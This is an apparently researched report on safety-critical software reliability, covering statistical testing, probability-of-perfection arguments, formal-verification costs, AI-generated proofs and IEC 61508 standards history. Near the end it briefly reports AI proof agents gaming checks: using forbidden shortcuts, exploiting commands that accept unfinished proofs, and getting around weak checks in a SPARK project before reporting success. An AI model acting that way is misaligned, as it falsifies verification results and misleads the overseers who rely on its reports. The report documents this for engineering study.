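*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a similar table from an informative annex of IEC 61508. The table uses the stricter end of each range, so its SIL 4 figure is ten times larger, at 4.6 billion hours.

A supplier of a reactor shutdown system could run 46,000 simulated demands, and the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software recommends this kind of statistical testing where practicable. The tests have to reflect real operation and be independent of each other, and the program that checks the results, called the oracle, has to detect every failure. For a reactor, the test data may have to come from a simulator of plant faults, which also needs validation.

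Railway signalling and flight control run all the time, so they fall in the first column. Butler and Finelli calculate how long testing would take for a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second. A program that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years, while one that receives ten inputs a second, as a flight control system does, would need 1.14 million years.

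Engineers have looked for ways to shorten the test, such as running many copies at once. A thousand copies would cut 52,500 years to about 52. Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies for an hour gives no confidence that the software will run for two hours. In one of their examples, a program adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, so any number of copies could pass a test that ends before that run.

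Another approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause them. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

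Faster computers have helped since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that it had become feasible to simulate very extensive testing. But the more tests a program passes, the more the result depends on whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted.

The remaining possibility is to have good reasons to trust the program before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no prior opinion, who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To expect a million failure-free hours after such a short test, the observer would have to have expected close to a million before it. A proof could be one source of that confidence if someone could determine how much confidence it justifies.

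### The probability that a program has no faults

In the best-known attempt to turn a proof into a failure rate, an assessor first asks how likely the program is to contain any fault that could cause a dangerous failure, and only then considers the failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a program without such faults "perfect".

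A program is either faulty or fault-free, so its probability of failing on a given demand is the sum of two terms:

P(failure) = P(faulty) × P(failure given faulty) + P(fault-free) × P(failure given fault-free)

A fault-free program never fails, so the second term is zero:

P(failure) = P(faulty) × P(failure given faulty)

A proof mainly affects the probability that the program is faulty, while statistical testing mainly affects the estimate of how often it would fail if it were. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a shutdown program is faulty, and that a faulty one would fail once in 1,000 demands. The overall probability of failure on a demand is then one in 100,000, at the strict end of SIL 4. Supporting the once-in-1,000 figure takes about 4,600 failure-free tests, whereas supporting the overall figure by testing alone would take about 460,000.

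For a program that runs all the time, the gain is the same but may not be enough. With a 1% chance of a fault, the SIL 4 target still requires that a faulty version fail no more than once in a million hours, and confirming that by testing would take about 525 years. To shorten the test to about five years, the assessor would have to put the chance of a fault at one in 10,000. These figures are rough because they treat a confidence limit from testing as a known failure rate.

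A probability of perfection is also useful for equipment with a long life. A program with a constant failure rate becomes more likely to have failed the longer it runs, however low the rate. If the chance of perfection is 99%, there is at least a 99% chance that the software will never fail dangerously, however many trains use it and for however many years. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* gives two uses for such claims, one in arguing for lifetime freedom from failure and the other in systems with two channels.

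### A bound for two channels

The second use came out of the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults, so the requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

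If both channels were ordinary software and each failed once in 1,000 demands, it would be wrong to multiply the two figures and claim one failure in a million, because a demand that is hard for one team of programmers is often hard for another. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

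Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem when one channel is simple enough that it might be perfect. Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a demand, and *p*B the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect.

1. If A works, or if B is perfect, the system is safe. It can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A fails.
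3. B either has a fault or does not, and this is the same on every demand. For someone who already knows *p*A, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail this time. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

P(system fails) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

In practice nobody knows *p*A and *p*B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. If A fails in testing because the engineers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor should worry about B as well. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a third number, *C*, and assume that the system always fails if a shared problem exists:

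P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*A × *P*B

Here *P*A and *P*B are the assessor's estimates excluding the shared problems. With 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the SIL 4 range for a function that acts on demand. Testing the whole system to that level would take about 230,000 failure-free demands.

Improving the channels further achieves little. If *P*A and *P*B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵ because of *C*. British nuclear guidance recommends 10⁻⁵ as the limit for claims about common-cause faults. A developer who has proved channel B would therefore gain more from looking for mistakes in the requirements both channels share than from refining the proof.

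The bound assumes that either channel can make the system safe alone and that the two share very little equipment. The calculation leaves out hardware failures, which an assessor has to add. It also covers only failures to act, not unnecessary shutdowns.

A train or an aircraft often cannot just switch off, so Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to a complex controller checked by a simple monitor. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is then at most the controller's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus an allowance for shared parts such as sensors. Such a monitor at the level crossing would probably use the same train sensors as the controller, so neither would detect a train that the sensors missed.

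A monitor can also do harm by acting when it should not. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, so a proof of its code against that specification would have succeeded.

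### Where would the 1% come from?

The arithmetic is sound, but it requires an estimate of the probability that the proved program is faulty. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities and that they "have little idea what values might be assessed in practice".

A valid proof is not enough for perfection in their sense, so the assessor also has to allow for a wrong specification, gaps in what the proof covers and faulty tools. Littlewood and Strigini add that an assessor who finds a mistake in a proof learns almost nothing about the program's failure rate, which could still be very high or very low.

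A track record would help. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an assessor who starts with no opinion of a method and has seen it succeed *n* times out of *n*. The probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is about 92%. To reach 99%, the assessor would need 98 comparable proved programs with no faults, and to reach 99.99%, 9,998 of them. Nobody can observe such a success directly, because a program that has shown no faults so far may still contain some.

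The industry has not kept such a record. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Studies that looked for bugs in proved compilers and distributed systems provide some data, but a handful of research systems can't support a figure of one in 10,000 for a signalling product.

In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues model how the probability that a program is perfect changes as it runs without failing. In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo address the case where doubts about two channels are linked. Littlewood and Rushby describe the resulting rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that channel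 A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that channel B's chance of imperfection is below one in 10,000, can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. That leaves a 15% chance that the system is worse than claimed, and the rule doesn't limit how much worse.

### Should software have a number at all?

Littlewood and Strigini think a proof should be turned into a failure rate, because the rest of the risk assessment uses numbers. If the safety case for a plant assumes a failure probability for its computer, somebody has to justify that figure. They wrote that the aviation approach required a very low probability of failure and then, since nobody could demonstrate it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". Ashmore takes a more moderate view in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014),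 written at a British defence laboratory. Ashmore argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case, so standards are unlikely to make quantification an explicit objective. A developer who merely follows the standard may then miss chances to reduce risk.

Daniels and Tudor reject failure rates for most software. They cite DO-178C, which does not let developers derive a failure rate from a software level. The usual statistical models assume that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs, but a stored value or a change in its surroundings can break this assumption. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run without fault for almost four years, and fail on 29 February 2020. They prefer to use formal methods wherever practicable, backed up by testing, though Tudor's company develops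 a formal verification tool.

Their examples are good warnings, but they don't show that failure rates are meaningless. A test that never includes 29 February does not reflect real operation, so it fails the regulators' first condition. The harder problem is that a tester may not know which conditions matter without examining the program. An engineer trying to prove the program correct for every date would have to deal with leap years. Daniels and Tudor accept that the statistical assumption might hold for a simple safety interlock that stores no data.

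The two sides also agree that testing cannot demonstrate the highest levels for complex software. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that society should either rely less on such software or openly accept the uncertainty. Daniels and Tudor cite aviation's safety record as evidence that certification without failure rates works. That record is more reassuring about aircraft already in service than about a new kind of system with no history.

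Ladkin (2013), in *IEC 61508 Weaknesses and Anomalies*, argues that numerical targets apply to software under IEC 61508 because software inherits the target of the function it performs. In Ladkin's view, the best current methods can show only that software meets SIL 1. At SIL 2 and above, the developer would have to show that the software is perfect, which is feasible only for simple programs. Ladkin considers it wrong for a standard to routinely require what is infeasible.

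Nuclear regulators take a position between these. The task force says there is no way to measure the reliability of a computer-based system precisely, and that estimates usually come from expert judgement. Where a project sets numerical targets, the task force's members agree that claims below 10⁻⁴ for a single software-based system "shall be treated with extreme caution". They also forbid developers to claim that several unreliable systems together make a reliable one, for instance that four systems that each fail once in ten demands are equal to one that fails once in 10,000. Their chapter on reliability mentions formal methods only as an example of a technique that a standard may recommend at a given level, and gives no way to convert a proof into a probability.

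Targets have become stricter despite this caution. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article, the protection system at Sizewell B needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ on demand, and the one for a proposed new British reactor needed 10⁻⁹.

### Do the technique tables do any better?

Each integrity level in IEC 61508 and EN 50716 has both a numerical target range and a column of ratings for methods. The hazard analysis sets the target, and the target determines the column, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from the techniques used. Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 had not agreed on what a developer could claim about a system's dependability after following the practices for a given SIL.

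The railway tables show the gap clearly because they ask for the same techniques at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Ladkin goes further and calls tables graded by SIL "misleading and inappropriate", arguing that methods known to produce good software are best practice at every level. Grading has an economic justification, since it directs the most expensive work to the most dangerous functions, and Littlewood and Strigini accept it as reasonable in principle. But it gives no reason to believe that software built with the techniques listed for a level will achieve that level's target failure rate.

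Littlewood and Strigini argue that recommended practices, which aim to prevent and remove faults, are evidence that a program may be perfect, but not direct evidence of any particular failure rate. This applies to coding standards, reviews and traceability as much as to proof. If a committee requires the first three without a way to convert them into failures per hour, it cannot consistently cite the lack of such a conversion as a reason to leave proof optional.

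Statistical testing is the exception because it produces a failure rate. According to Daniels and Tudor, IEC 61508 highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4. A developer of a shutdown system could follow that recommendation, but a function that runs continuously would need 4.6 billion hours without a failure, according to the standard's annex.

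## What does formal verification cost, and is AI changing that?

Complete proofs of real software used to be very expensive. Around 2009, a proof covering fewer than 9,000 lines of code, the core of a small operating system, took at least 12 person-years. AI models have made proofs much cheaper to construct, especially since late 2025, but they have helped less with related work such as deciding whether the specification is right.

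### What engineers spend the money on

That operating-system core is seL4, which keeps the programs on a computer separate from each other. Its developers proved that the C code does what a formal specification says. They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step. The 8,700 lines of C needed about 165,000 lines of proof, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026). *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, estimates that the work took about 12 person-years and cost $350 per line, or roughly $3 million in all. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives 22 person-years. The higher figure probably includes the general tools and libraries that the team built along the way, which later projects could reuse.

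Other projects took far more or far less work per line, depending on what the engineers tried to prove. The memory manager in Zephyr, an operating system for small embedded devices, has only about 400 lines of C. *Rely-guarantee Reasoning about Concurrent Memory Management* (2023) reports that verifying it took 26 person-months and 34,000 lines of specification and proof. Several tasks can run this code at once, so the proof has to cover every way their steps can interleave. At the other extreme, Praxis built a security system for MULTOS smart cards with a formal specification in Z and used SPARK for the most critical functions. Amey reports that the project produced 28 lines per person per day, or about 6,000 a year.

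| Project | Use of formal methods | Lines of code per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| MULTOS security system | Formal specification, with SPARK for critical functions | about 6,000 |
| seL4 | Proof of all the C code against its specification | 400 to 700 |
| Zephyr memory manager | Proof of concurrent code, including security | about 180 |

The MULTOS figure covers the whole project, from requirements to testing, while the other two cover only verification, so the real gap is wider. A claim that formal methods are too expensive, or that they pay for themselves, means little unless the person making it says which of these figures they mean.

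For a full proof, most of the effort goes into constructing it, and the effort rises steeply with the size of the specification. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, cites two studies of seL4. One found that effort is proportional to the length of the proof, and the other that the length grows with the square of the size of the property. Doubling the specification therefore roughly quadruples the work. If engineers can split a specification of size *s* into *k* independent parts, the work falls from *s*² to:

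*k* × (*s*/*k*)² = *s*²/*k*

Ten independent modules would need a tenth of the effort. The LionsOS designers rely on this, building the system from small modules with narrow interfaces and using seL4 to isolate the modules from one another. In practice the parts are seldom fully independent. Members of the seL4 project, quoted by Donaldson, found that interfaces between parts of a proof "are rarely small or stable".

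Specifications are shorter than proofs. In CompCert, the verified compiler that Airbus uses, about 4,000 of the 42,000 lines define what programs in each language mean, 6,000 are the compiler and 32,000 are the proof. But writing a specification takes more effort than its length suggests, because a mistake in it would undermine both the compiler and the proof. Hall argued in 1990 that the mathematics of specification is easy enough for any practising engineer, but Donaldson, who worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, found it harder.

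There seem to be no published figures for the cost of qualifying a proof tool, even from Airbus, which has used such tools since 2002. Qualification addresses the risk of bugs in the tool itself, and this risk is real. Donaldson describes how researchers found fifty bugs in Frama-C, the tool behind Airbus's unit proofs, by running randomly generated programs through it. Its developers then fixed the bugs. Proof assistants such as Isabelle are easier to trust because a small central program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. A fault elsewhere in the tool can waste an engineer's time but should not let a false proof through.

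The training needed depends on the method. Airbus gave its developers a 12-day course, but they had highly automated tools and specialists to call on. Until recently, usually only research groups with years of experience attempted large proofs in a proof assistant like Isabelle.

Developers then have to do more verification work whenever the program changes. Adding one feature to seL4, a new way for programs to reply to each other's requests, took about a person-year of re-verification, roughly a twelfth of the lower estimate for the original proof. With automatic provers, a different problem is that proofs can stop working after small and apparently unrelated edits. Donaldson reports that this has happened at Amazon Web Services, which uses a verification language called Dafny. On its authorization service, the problem grew with the code until it delayed releases.

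### What practitioners say holds them back

In a 2020 survey, 130 experts in formal methods were asked what limits the use of these methods in industry, and they could choose several answers. The most common answer, at 72%, was that engineers lack training, followed by the limitations of academic tools and poor integration with industrial design processes, both at 67%. Only 27% said that formal methods cost too much for no immediate benefit. But training and better tools also cost money, and several respondents commented that the initial investment prevents a quick return. About 59% expected formal methods to become profitable in the medium and long term, and 15% immediately.

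These respondents had mostly built their careers on formal methods, so their optimism about profit is not surprising. Their complaints are more informative. One wrote that some standards still mention 1980s methods such as VDM and Z, and that this delays newer ones.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed 216 practitioners and researchers, some of whom had never used formal methods. Two thirds of those who gave a rating called scalability (handling large and varied systems) a tough obstacle. Skills and education came second, at about half. More experienced respondents were more likely to call scalability tough, so the concern is not limited to people who have never used the methods. Respondents rated keeping proofs up to date as the least difficult of the seven obstacles, which is odd given what happened at seL4 and Amazon. Perhaps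 few of them had maintained a large proof for long.

More recently, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, put much of the blame on the field itself. In the abstract of a talk for the seL4 Summit (2026), Dehnel-Wild lists a history of over-promising, tools that are painful to use, and work that tends to stay in the laboratory.

### Did industry reject formal methods on cost?

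Amey argued in 2004 that the software industry adopts and drops technologies without analysing them, as it did when it rushed into object-oriented programming and UML. He therefore rejected the explanation that take-up of formal methods is low because companies carefully examined the business case and found little advantage. He argued that the available evidence favoured formal methods. On the C-130J, Lockheed's development costs fell to a quarter of what the company had expected, mainly because engineers had fewer bugs to correct and so had to repeat far fewer of the expensive tests for DO-178B Level A. On CDIS, an air traffic system, productivity was at least as good as on similar projects without formal methods.

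Amey's cost figures all come from projects that used his employer's methods or products, and he chose those projects because they were successes. Some people did look at the costs before rejecting proof. Studies funded by the British defence ministry had found proofs of correctness expensive by the early 1990s. But 58% of the experts surveyed in 2020 said that managers are not aware of formal methods, in which case those managers would not have weighed the costs at all.

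Amey is probably right about formal specification and languages such as SPARK, which many companies seem never to have evaluated. But at $350 a line, full proof of a million lines of code would have cost $350 million, and a company could decide against that without a careful study.

### The US defence department's account

The US defence department now treats cost as partly a problem of perception. A Senate committee directed it to plan how to move formal methods from research into production, and Shull, a senior official for software, presented the draft strategy on 11 May in *Provable Security* (2026). The obstacles Shull listed include a shortage of expertise in government and industry, a "misconception" that formal methods require prohibitive cost and time, and a lack of policy that recognises and rewards their use. The tools are also hard to fit into existing development work. The strategy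 proposes graded levels of formality.

The main evidence on cost is a 2025 assessment by the department's acquisition office, which found that formal methods had positive effects on cost, quality and schedule for a product developed under realistic conditions. Shull's slides do not name the product or give figures, so an outsider can't tell how large the savings were or what baseline the office used. The department also plans to define measures for comparing the cost-effectiveness of formal methods with that of other security techniques. Those measures would make it easier to justify calling the cost a misconception.

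Better data may come from the department's research agency, DARPA, which has developed many formal methods tools. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes pilot projects of about 24 months each on working military systems. The pilots will measure the cost, time and expertise needed, as well as the effect on security. The first pilot is on the MQ-9 Reaper drone, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). Testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon system can take 12 to 18 months, and the Air Force hopes to shorten this by moving some of the verification into development.

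No results seem to be out yet. DARPA announced the Reaper project in June 2025, so a 24-month project would finish around mid-2027 at the earliest. The Air Force chose the Reaper partly because it expected fewer technical and cultural obstacles, so other programmes may find the work harder. DARPA is also funding smaller projects in which specialists attack a system before and after developers apply the tools. This comparison should give a clearer measure of the benefit.

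*Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), by an independent National Academies committee, found formal verification mature enough for at least the most critical components, and reported that commercial developers had found it could speed up later changes. The committee saw no use of it in defence systems, though it thought there might be some in classified work. Shull counts more than 20 successful transfers from DARPA to procurement programmes. To address the skills shortage, the committee proposed sending DARPA-funded "formal methods engineers" into a few programmes to build the critical components themselves.

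### Can AI write the proofs?

Researchers have used machine learning to write proofs since at least 2019, but until recently most attempts failed. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists eight earlier systems for the proof assistant Coq. Each proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems its developers tried it on.

Results on seL4 have improved quickly. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports a system that proved 52% of 660 seL4 theorems, compared with 27% for earlier work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports up to 78% on a different set, which may not be equally difficult.

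Kan and colleagues got even better results with a simpler method. They took Iris, a library of theorems for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. For each lemma (an intermediate theorem) in its four core modules, they deleted the existing proof and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, to write a new one. Coq checked each attempt. If a step failed, a control program sent the agent the failing line, the error message and the goal left to prove, and the agent tried again, up to 30 times.

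The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79% of them on the first try, in about 380 hours of model time. The hardest lemma took 4.7 hours. The agent also proved all 217 lemmas the researchers chose from a verification of Rust's standard libraries, including the locks that stop two tasks from changing the same data at once.

However, human experts had already done much of the work by choosing the definitions and breaking the theory into lemmas, each of which could build on earlier ones. The original proofs are also public, so the model may have seen them during training. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial cases, the new proofs differ from the old ones. The agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, another proof assistant, although matching proofs existed in Coq.

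Agents do less well when they have to organise the whole proof themselves. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 real software projects translated into Lean. The agents had 90 minutes to write the code for each project and prove that it met every specification. The best one, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The specifications it failed to prove tended to depend on a few shared invariants that it never found. These invariants are statements like *c* = *n* in the level-crossing proof, but they have to hold across a whole program.

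Ye and colleagues left out most concurrent programs and did not test whether agents could keep proofs up to date. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. The pattern of failure still matters because a safety case usually needs the whole proof, and a program with 87% of its properties proved may violate some of the other 13%.

In the project closest to embedded safety software, AI agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK that runs directly on the hardware, without an operating system. The SPARK prover confirmed 49,280 conditions. The developers estimated that supervising the agents cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. For most of the code, though, they proved only the absence of run-time errors, and full correctness only for selected functions.

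Model fees are low for small proofs. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) reports an average of $0.36 to $1.03 for the main proof phase of each verification condition, one of the many logical statements a tool has to prove about a program. The tests included real C code from operating systems. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports spending about $140 on roughly 2,000 lines of proof, plus several rounds of human review, whose cost it describes as harder to measure.

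At that rate, the model fees for 165,000 lines of seL4 proof would be under $12,000. This is almost certainly too low, because large proofs are harder to keep consistent. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates $0.9 million to $1.8 million for a proof on the scale of seL4, and describes the fees of existing proof agents as prohibitive. Even the higher figure is well below the original $3 million. But the two estimates differ by a factor of around a hundred, so nobody yet has a reliable price for a proof of this size.

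Some suppliers may not be able to send their code to an outside AI company and would need a model they can run themselves. Kan and colleagues tried one such model, Kimi K2.6, on 40 lemmas with short proofs. It proved them all but took about seven times as long as Anthropic's model. It often failed to prove lemmas that needed more than about fifty lines.

### Long proofs and embedded software

Proof length is less of an obstacle than it was. Kan and colleagues found that Anthropic's model could reliably write single proofs of more than 200 lines. A computer checks every step of the seL4 development, so nobody has to review all of its roughly 200,000 lines by hand, which few people could do.

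A machine-written proof can be long even when the theorem is easy. Kan and colleagues had a second agent tidy the accepted proofs, with Coq checking every rewrite. In the example they print, the first version spelled out trivial cases one by one, and the tidied version was about as short as the human expert's.

Embedded software is hard to verify for reasons that have little to do with the length of the proof. The specification of a signalling system can run to hundreds of pages, and the people who wrote it may have misunderstood the railway. The supplier also has to keep the proofs up to date as it releases new versions of the software over decades. Donaldson is now working on a project to verify the software that runs language models, which has an unusually clean specification for a large system because a model's output is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the text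 so far.

Embedded code also has to run fast enough on limited hardware. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one that met every specification but was less efficient. In a brake controller, such code could miss a deadline, and the proof would still succeed unless the specification included that deadline.

### Which costs remain

AI has clearly reduced the work of constructing proofs, and it may do the same for repairing them. Donaldson points to growing evidence that language models can update a proof after the code changes, which could make seL4's person-year of re-verification a much smaller job. Models can also build the software that connects a proof tool to a company's own code, and help beginners. Donaldson, for example, had never used Lean before proving a sizeable result in it with AI help.

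Suppliers will still have to qualify the program that checks the proofs. They have a good argument for not qualifying the AI model that writes the proofs, because the checker rejects any false step. That argument does not apply to a model that writes the specification, because a proof checker cannot detect that a specification is wrong.

Ye and colleagues reviewed all 2,705 of their specifications by hand and still missed some errors. Agents exposed a few of these by proving that no program could satisfy a specification, or that the reference code broke one. AI can therefore help find contradictions, as engineers did when they worked through the SHOLIS specification. But Ye and colleagues say this method cannot show that a specification is complete or describes the right behaviour. An AI model could probably prove the level-crossing rule in seconds, but the barrier would still come down too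 late if nobody had specified how long the arm takes to lower.

The SHOLIS team had to study the specification closely to construct its proofs. If an AI model does all the proving, engineers miss that study, so someone has to set aside time for it.

Somebody also has to prevent the AI from cheating. Of the specifications that the best agent in Vero failed to prove, graders rejected 14% because it used forbidden shortcuts. Kan and colleagues had to block commands that let Coq accept an unfinished proof. When checks were weak in the SPARK project, agents tried to get around them and then reported success. The project's developers also needed ordinary tests and human review to find defects that the prover could not detect.

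This work needs people who understand formal methods well, and AI may not increase their number. Donaldson expects fewer deep experts and many more people who know just enough to be effective, because beginners who can ask a model whenever they get stuck may learn less. That level of knowledge would suit a developer better than an assessor, who has to judge whether a supplier has proved the right thing.

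As proofs get cheaper, these other costs will make up more of the total. Suppose proof construction accounts for 80% of a project's cost and AI cuts that part by 90%. The total cost falls by 72%, and the share spent on specification, tools, training and review rises from 20% to about 71%.

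## Why have the standards committees stopped at a recommendation?

High cost gave developers a reason to avoid proof, but a committee could still have decided that proof was worth the money for SIL 4 software, as the British defence ministry did for safety-critical software in 1991. The IEC's committee has had other difficulties. "Formal methods" is too vague a term to make compulsory as it stands, and the voting rules favour text that nearly every country can accept. Many engineers also think developers should choose their own methods. Between 2010 and 2026 the IEC did a good deal to reduce the vagueness, but it does not seem to have made any kind of proof compulsory.

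### What would count as using formal methods?

If the IEC changed only the rating of formal methods at SIL 4, from "highly recommended" to "mandatory", the work of Ladkin's summer intern, who proves something about a design for course credit, would satisfy the standard on paper. A team that draws its design in UML and generates the C code automatically might also satisfy it.

*The Use of Formal Methods* lists what could still be wrong with the software. The intern may have misunderstood the requirements or the proof tool. The engineers may have changed the design after the intern checked it, perhaps because they noticed a missing requirement. Two members of the team may have read the same UML diagram differently, or the code generator may have a fault. Even a proof by an experienced engineer covers only the design, which the programmers may have implemented badly.

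A rule could exclude beginners by requiring qualified staff, but the term "formal methods" would still cover too much. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, writes that there are hundreds of formal methods and counts reliability block diagrams among them. Engineers use these diagrams to calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts, and a supplier could draw one without looking at the code.

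A requirement simply to use formal methods would guarantee little. Ladkin and the Finsbury Group drew up a list of 26 mature tasks, of which only five consist of proving something or checking a proof, such as proving that the source code fulfils the design. Another five involve generating tests from a specification or from the code. A supplier could generate tests from the level-crossing specification, run them, and truthfully say that it had used a formal method, without proving that the barrier stays down.

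Ladkin left out methods that had worked only in research projects, so a committee could not easily dismiss the list as academic. But the committee would have to decide which of the tasks to require, because Ladkin says a developer needs to do only some of them, and to do those well.

### How an IEC committee decides

IEC 61508 belongs to subcommittee SC 65A, which had 32 participating countries in 2018. Each country's national committee casts one vote. A new project needs the support of a simple majority of these countries, and at least five of them must name experts to do the work. The national committees comment on the experts' draft, then vote on a revised version and usually again on the final text.

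The IEC shares its voting rules with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. A standard passes if two thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count. If only the 32 participating countries voted, nine of them could block a standard.

These rules make a recommendation much easier to pass than a requirement. A country whose manufacturers never use proof loses nothing by voting for a recommendation, because those manufacturers can justify using another method. The same country would have a strong reason to vote against a text that made proof mandatory.

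The IEC says its decisions express "as nearly as possible, an international consensus of opinion", but there was little consensus on formal methods. Ladkin wrote in 2011 that one could see IEC 61508 either as a triumph of consensus-building in a quarrelsome discipline or as a lesson in what happens when people standardise by consensus when they have little of it.

### Fourteen years to a technical specification

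In 2010, when the standard's second edition came out, Ladkin began working in the German national committee to get a clearer account of formal methods, because the standard recommended them without explaining what they were or where to use them. By February 2013 he was close to agreeing a project, with support from the German economics ministry, to work out which methods were mature enough for standards.

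The formal proposal, which reached the countries in 2018, identified more than 20 properties of software and its documents that engineers could establish with formal methods and, in most cases, not without them. In *IEC Technical Specification on Formal Methods*, Ladkin (2018) told a mailing list that 20 countries had voted in favour, three more than the proposal needed. But only China, France, Germany and the UK had named experts, which left the project one country short. With about two weeks left, he appealed to engineers in 17 other countries to approach their national committees, since an email from any one of those committees would have been enough.

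At least 16 countries had therefore voted for the project without offering anyone to work on it. This looks more like indifference or a shortage of qualified people than opposition.

A fifth country presumably came forward, because the IEC published the result, IEC TS 61508-3-2, in August 2024. Germany adopted it as a national specification in February 2026. A technical specification ranks below a full international standard, and the IEC generally publishes one when a subject is not yet ready for a full standard.

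To address the vagueness, the IEC document defines 57 terms and replaces "formal methods" with "mathematical and logical techniques". Its central idea is the assurance point, which consists of two items, each a piece of software or a document, and a mathematically provable property that relates them. At the level crossing, the items could be the rule about the barrier and the controller's source code, and the property would be that the code obeys the rule. Another assurance point could pair the source code with the object code, and the property would be that both behave the same way. An assessor can then ask which of these properties the supplier has established, which is a much better question than whether the supplier "used formal methods".

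The introduction also acknowledges that a developer can use the methods recommended in the 2010 edition and still deliver software that fails at run time, although current techniques can rule out many types of run-time failure.

The specification does contain obligations, such as requiring a supplier to write an unambiguous, formal specification of the safety requirements. But these obligations bind only suppliers who claim to conform to the document, and a note further limits them to the parts of development where the supplier applies mathematical techniques. The supplier must justify which clauses it treats as relevant. A company that used these techniques only to look for run-time errors could apparently conform without proving that its design meets the safety requirements.

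### The third edition

A developer working to the 2010 edition can ignore the technical specification. The third edition of the software part, IEC 61508-3, cites the specification, which will make it harder to ignore.

The countries voted on a draft between February and May 2025. According to its foreword, the IEC had "clarified" the requirements for formal methods in every phase of development. The accompanying draft volume of definitions defines "formal methods", a term the second edition left unexplained. The draft volume of techniques (IEC, 2025) still describes formal proof in an annex that only gives guidance.

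A more telling change mentioned in the foreword is that the drafters restored semi-formal methods to their second-edition status, so an earlier draft must have altered it. The foreword gives no reason for the reversal. But if the tables otherwise work as before, a SIL 4 supplier can still draw a state diagram instead of writing a formal specification.

The committee also passed up an easy way to strengthen the standard by keeping the annex on rigour informative in the 2025 draft. In the second edition, this annex suggests the "highest rigour available" at SIL 4, which could have pushed developers towards proof if the committee had made the annex binding.

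The IEC registered the final text for approval on 1 June 2026, and voting closed on 13 November. Its project listing gives no result and still shows the edition as in development. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027. At this last stage, countries can only accept or reject the text, so the wording will not change unless they reject it.

The new edition probably does not make proof compulsory. In its list of changes, the requirements on formal methods are again listed as "clarified", while those for software tools are "new" and those for regression testing (repeating tests after a change) are "added". This is weak evidence, because the regression testing requirements were also listed as "clarified" in the 2025 draft. The return of semi-formal methods is better evidence.

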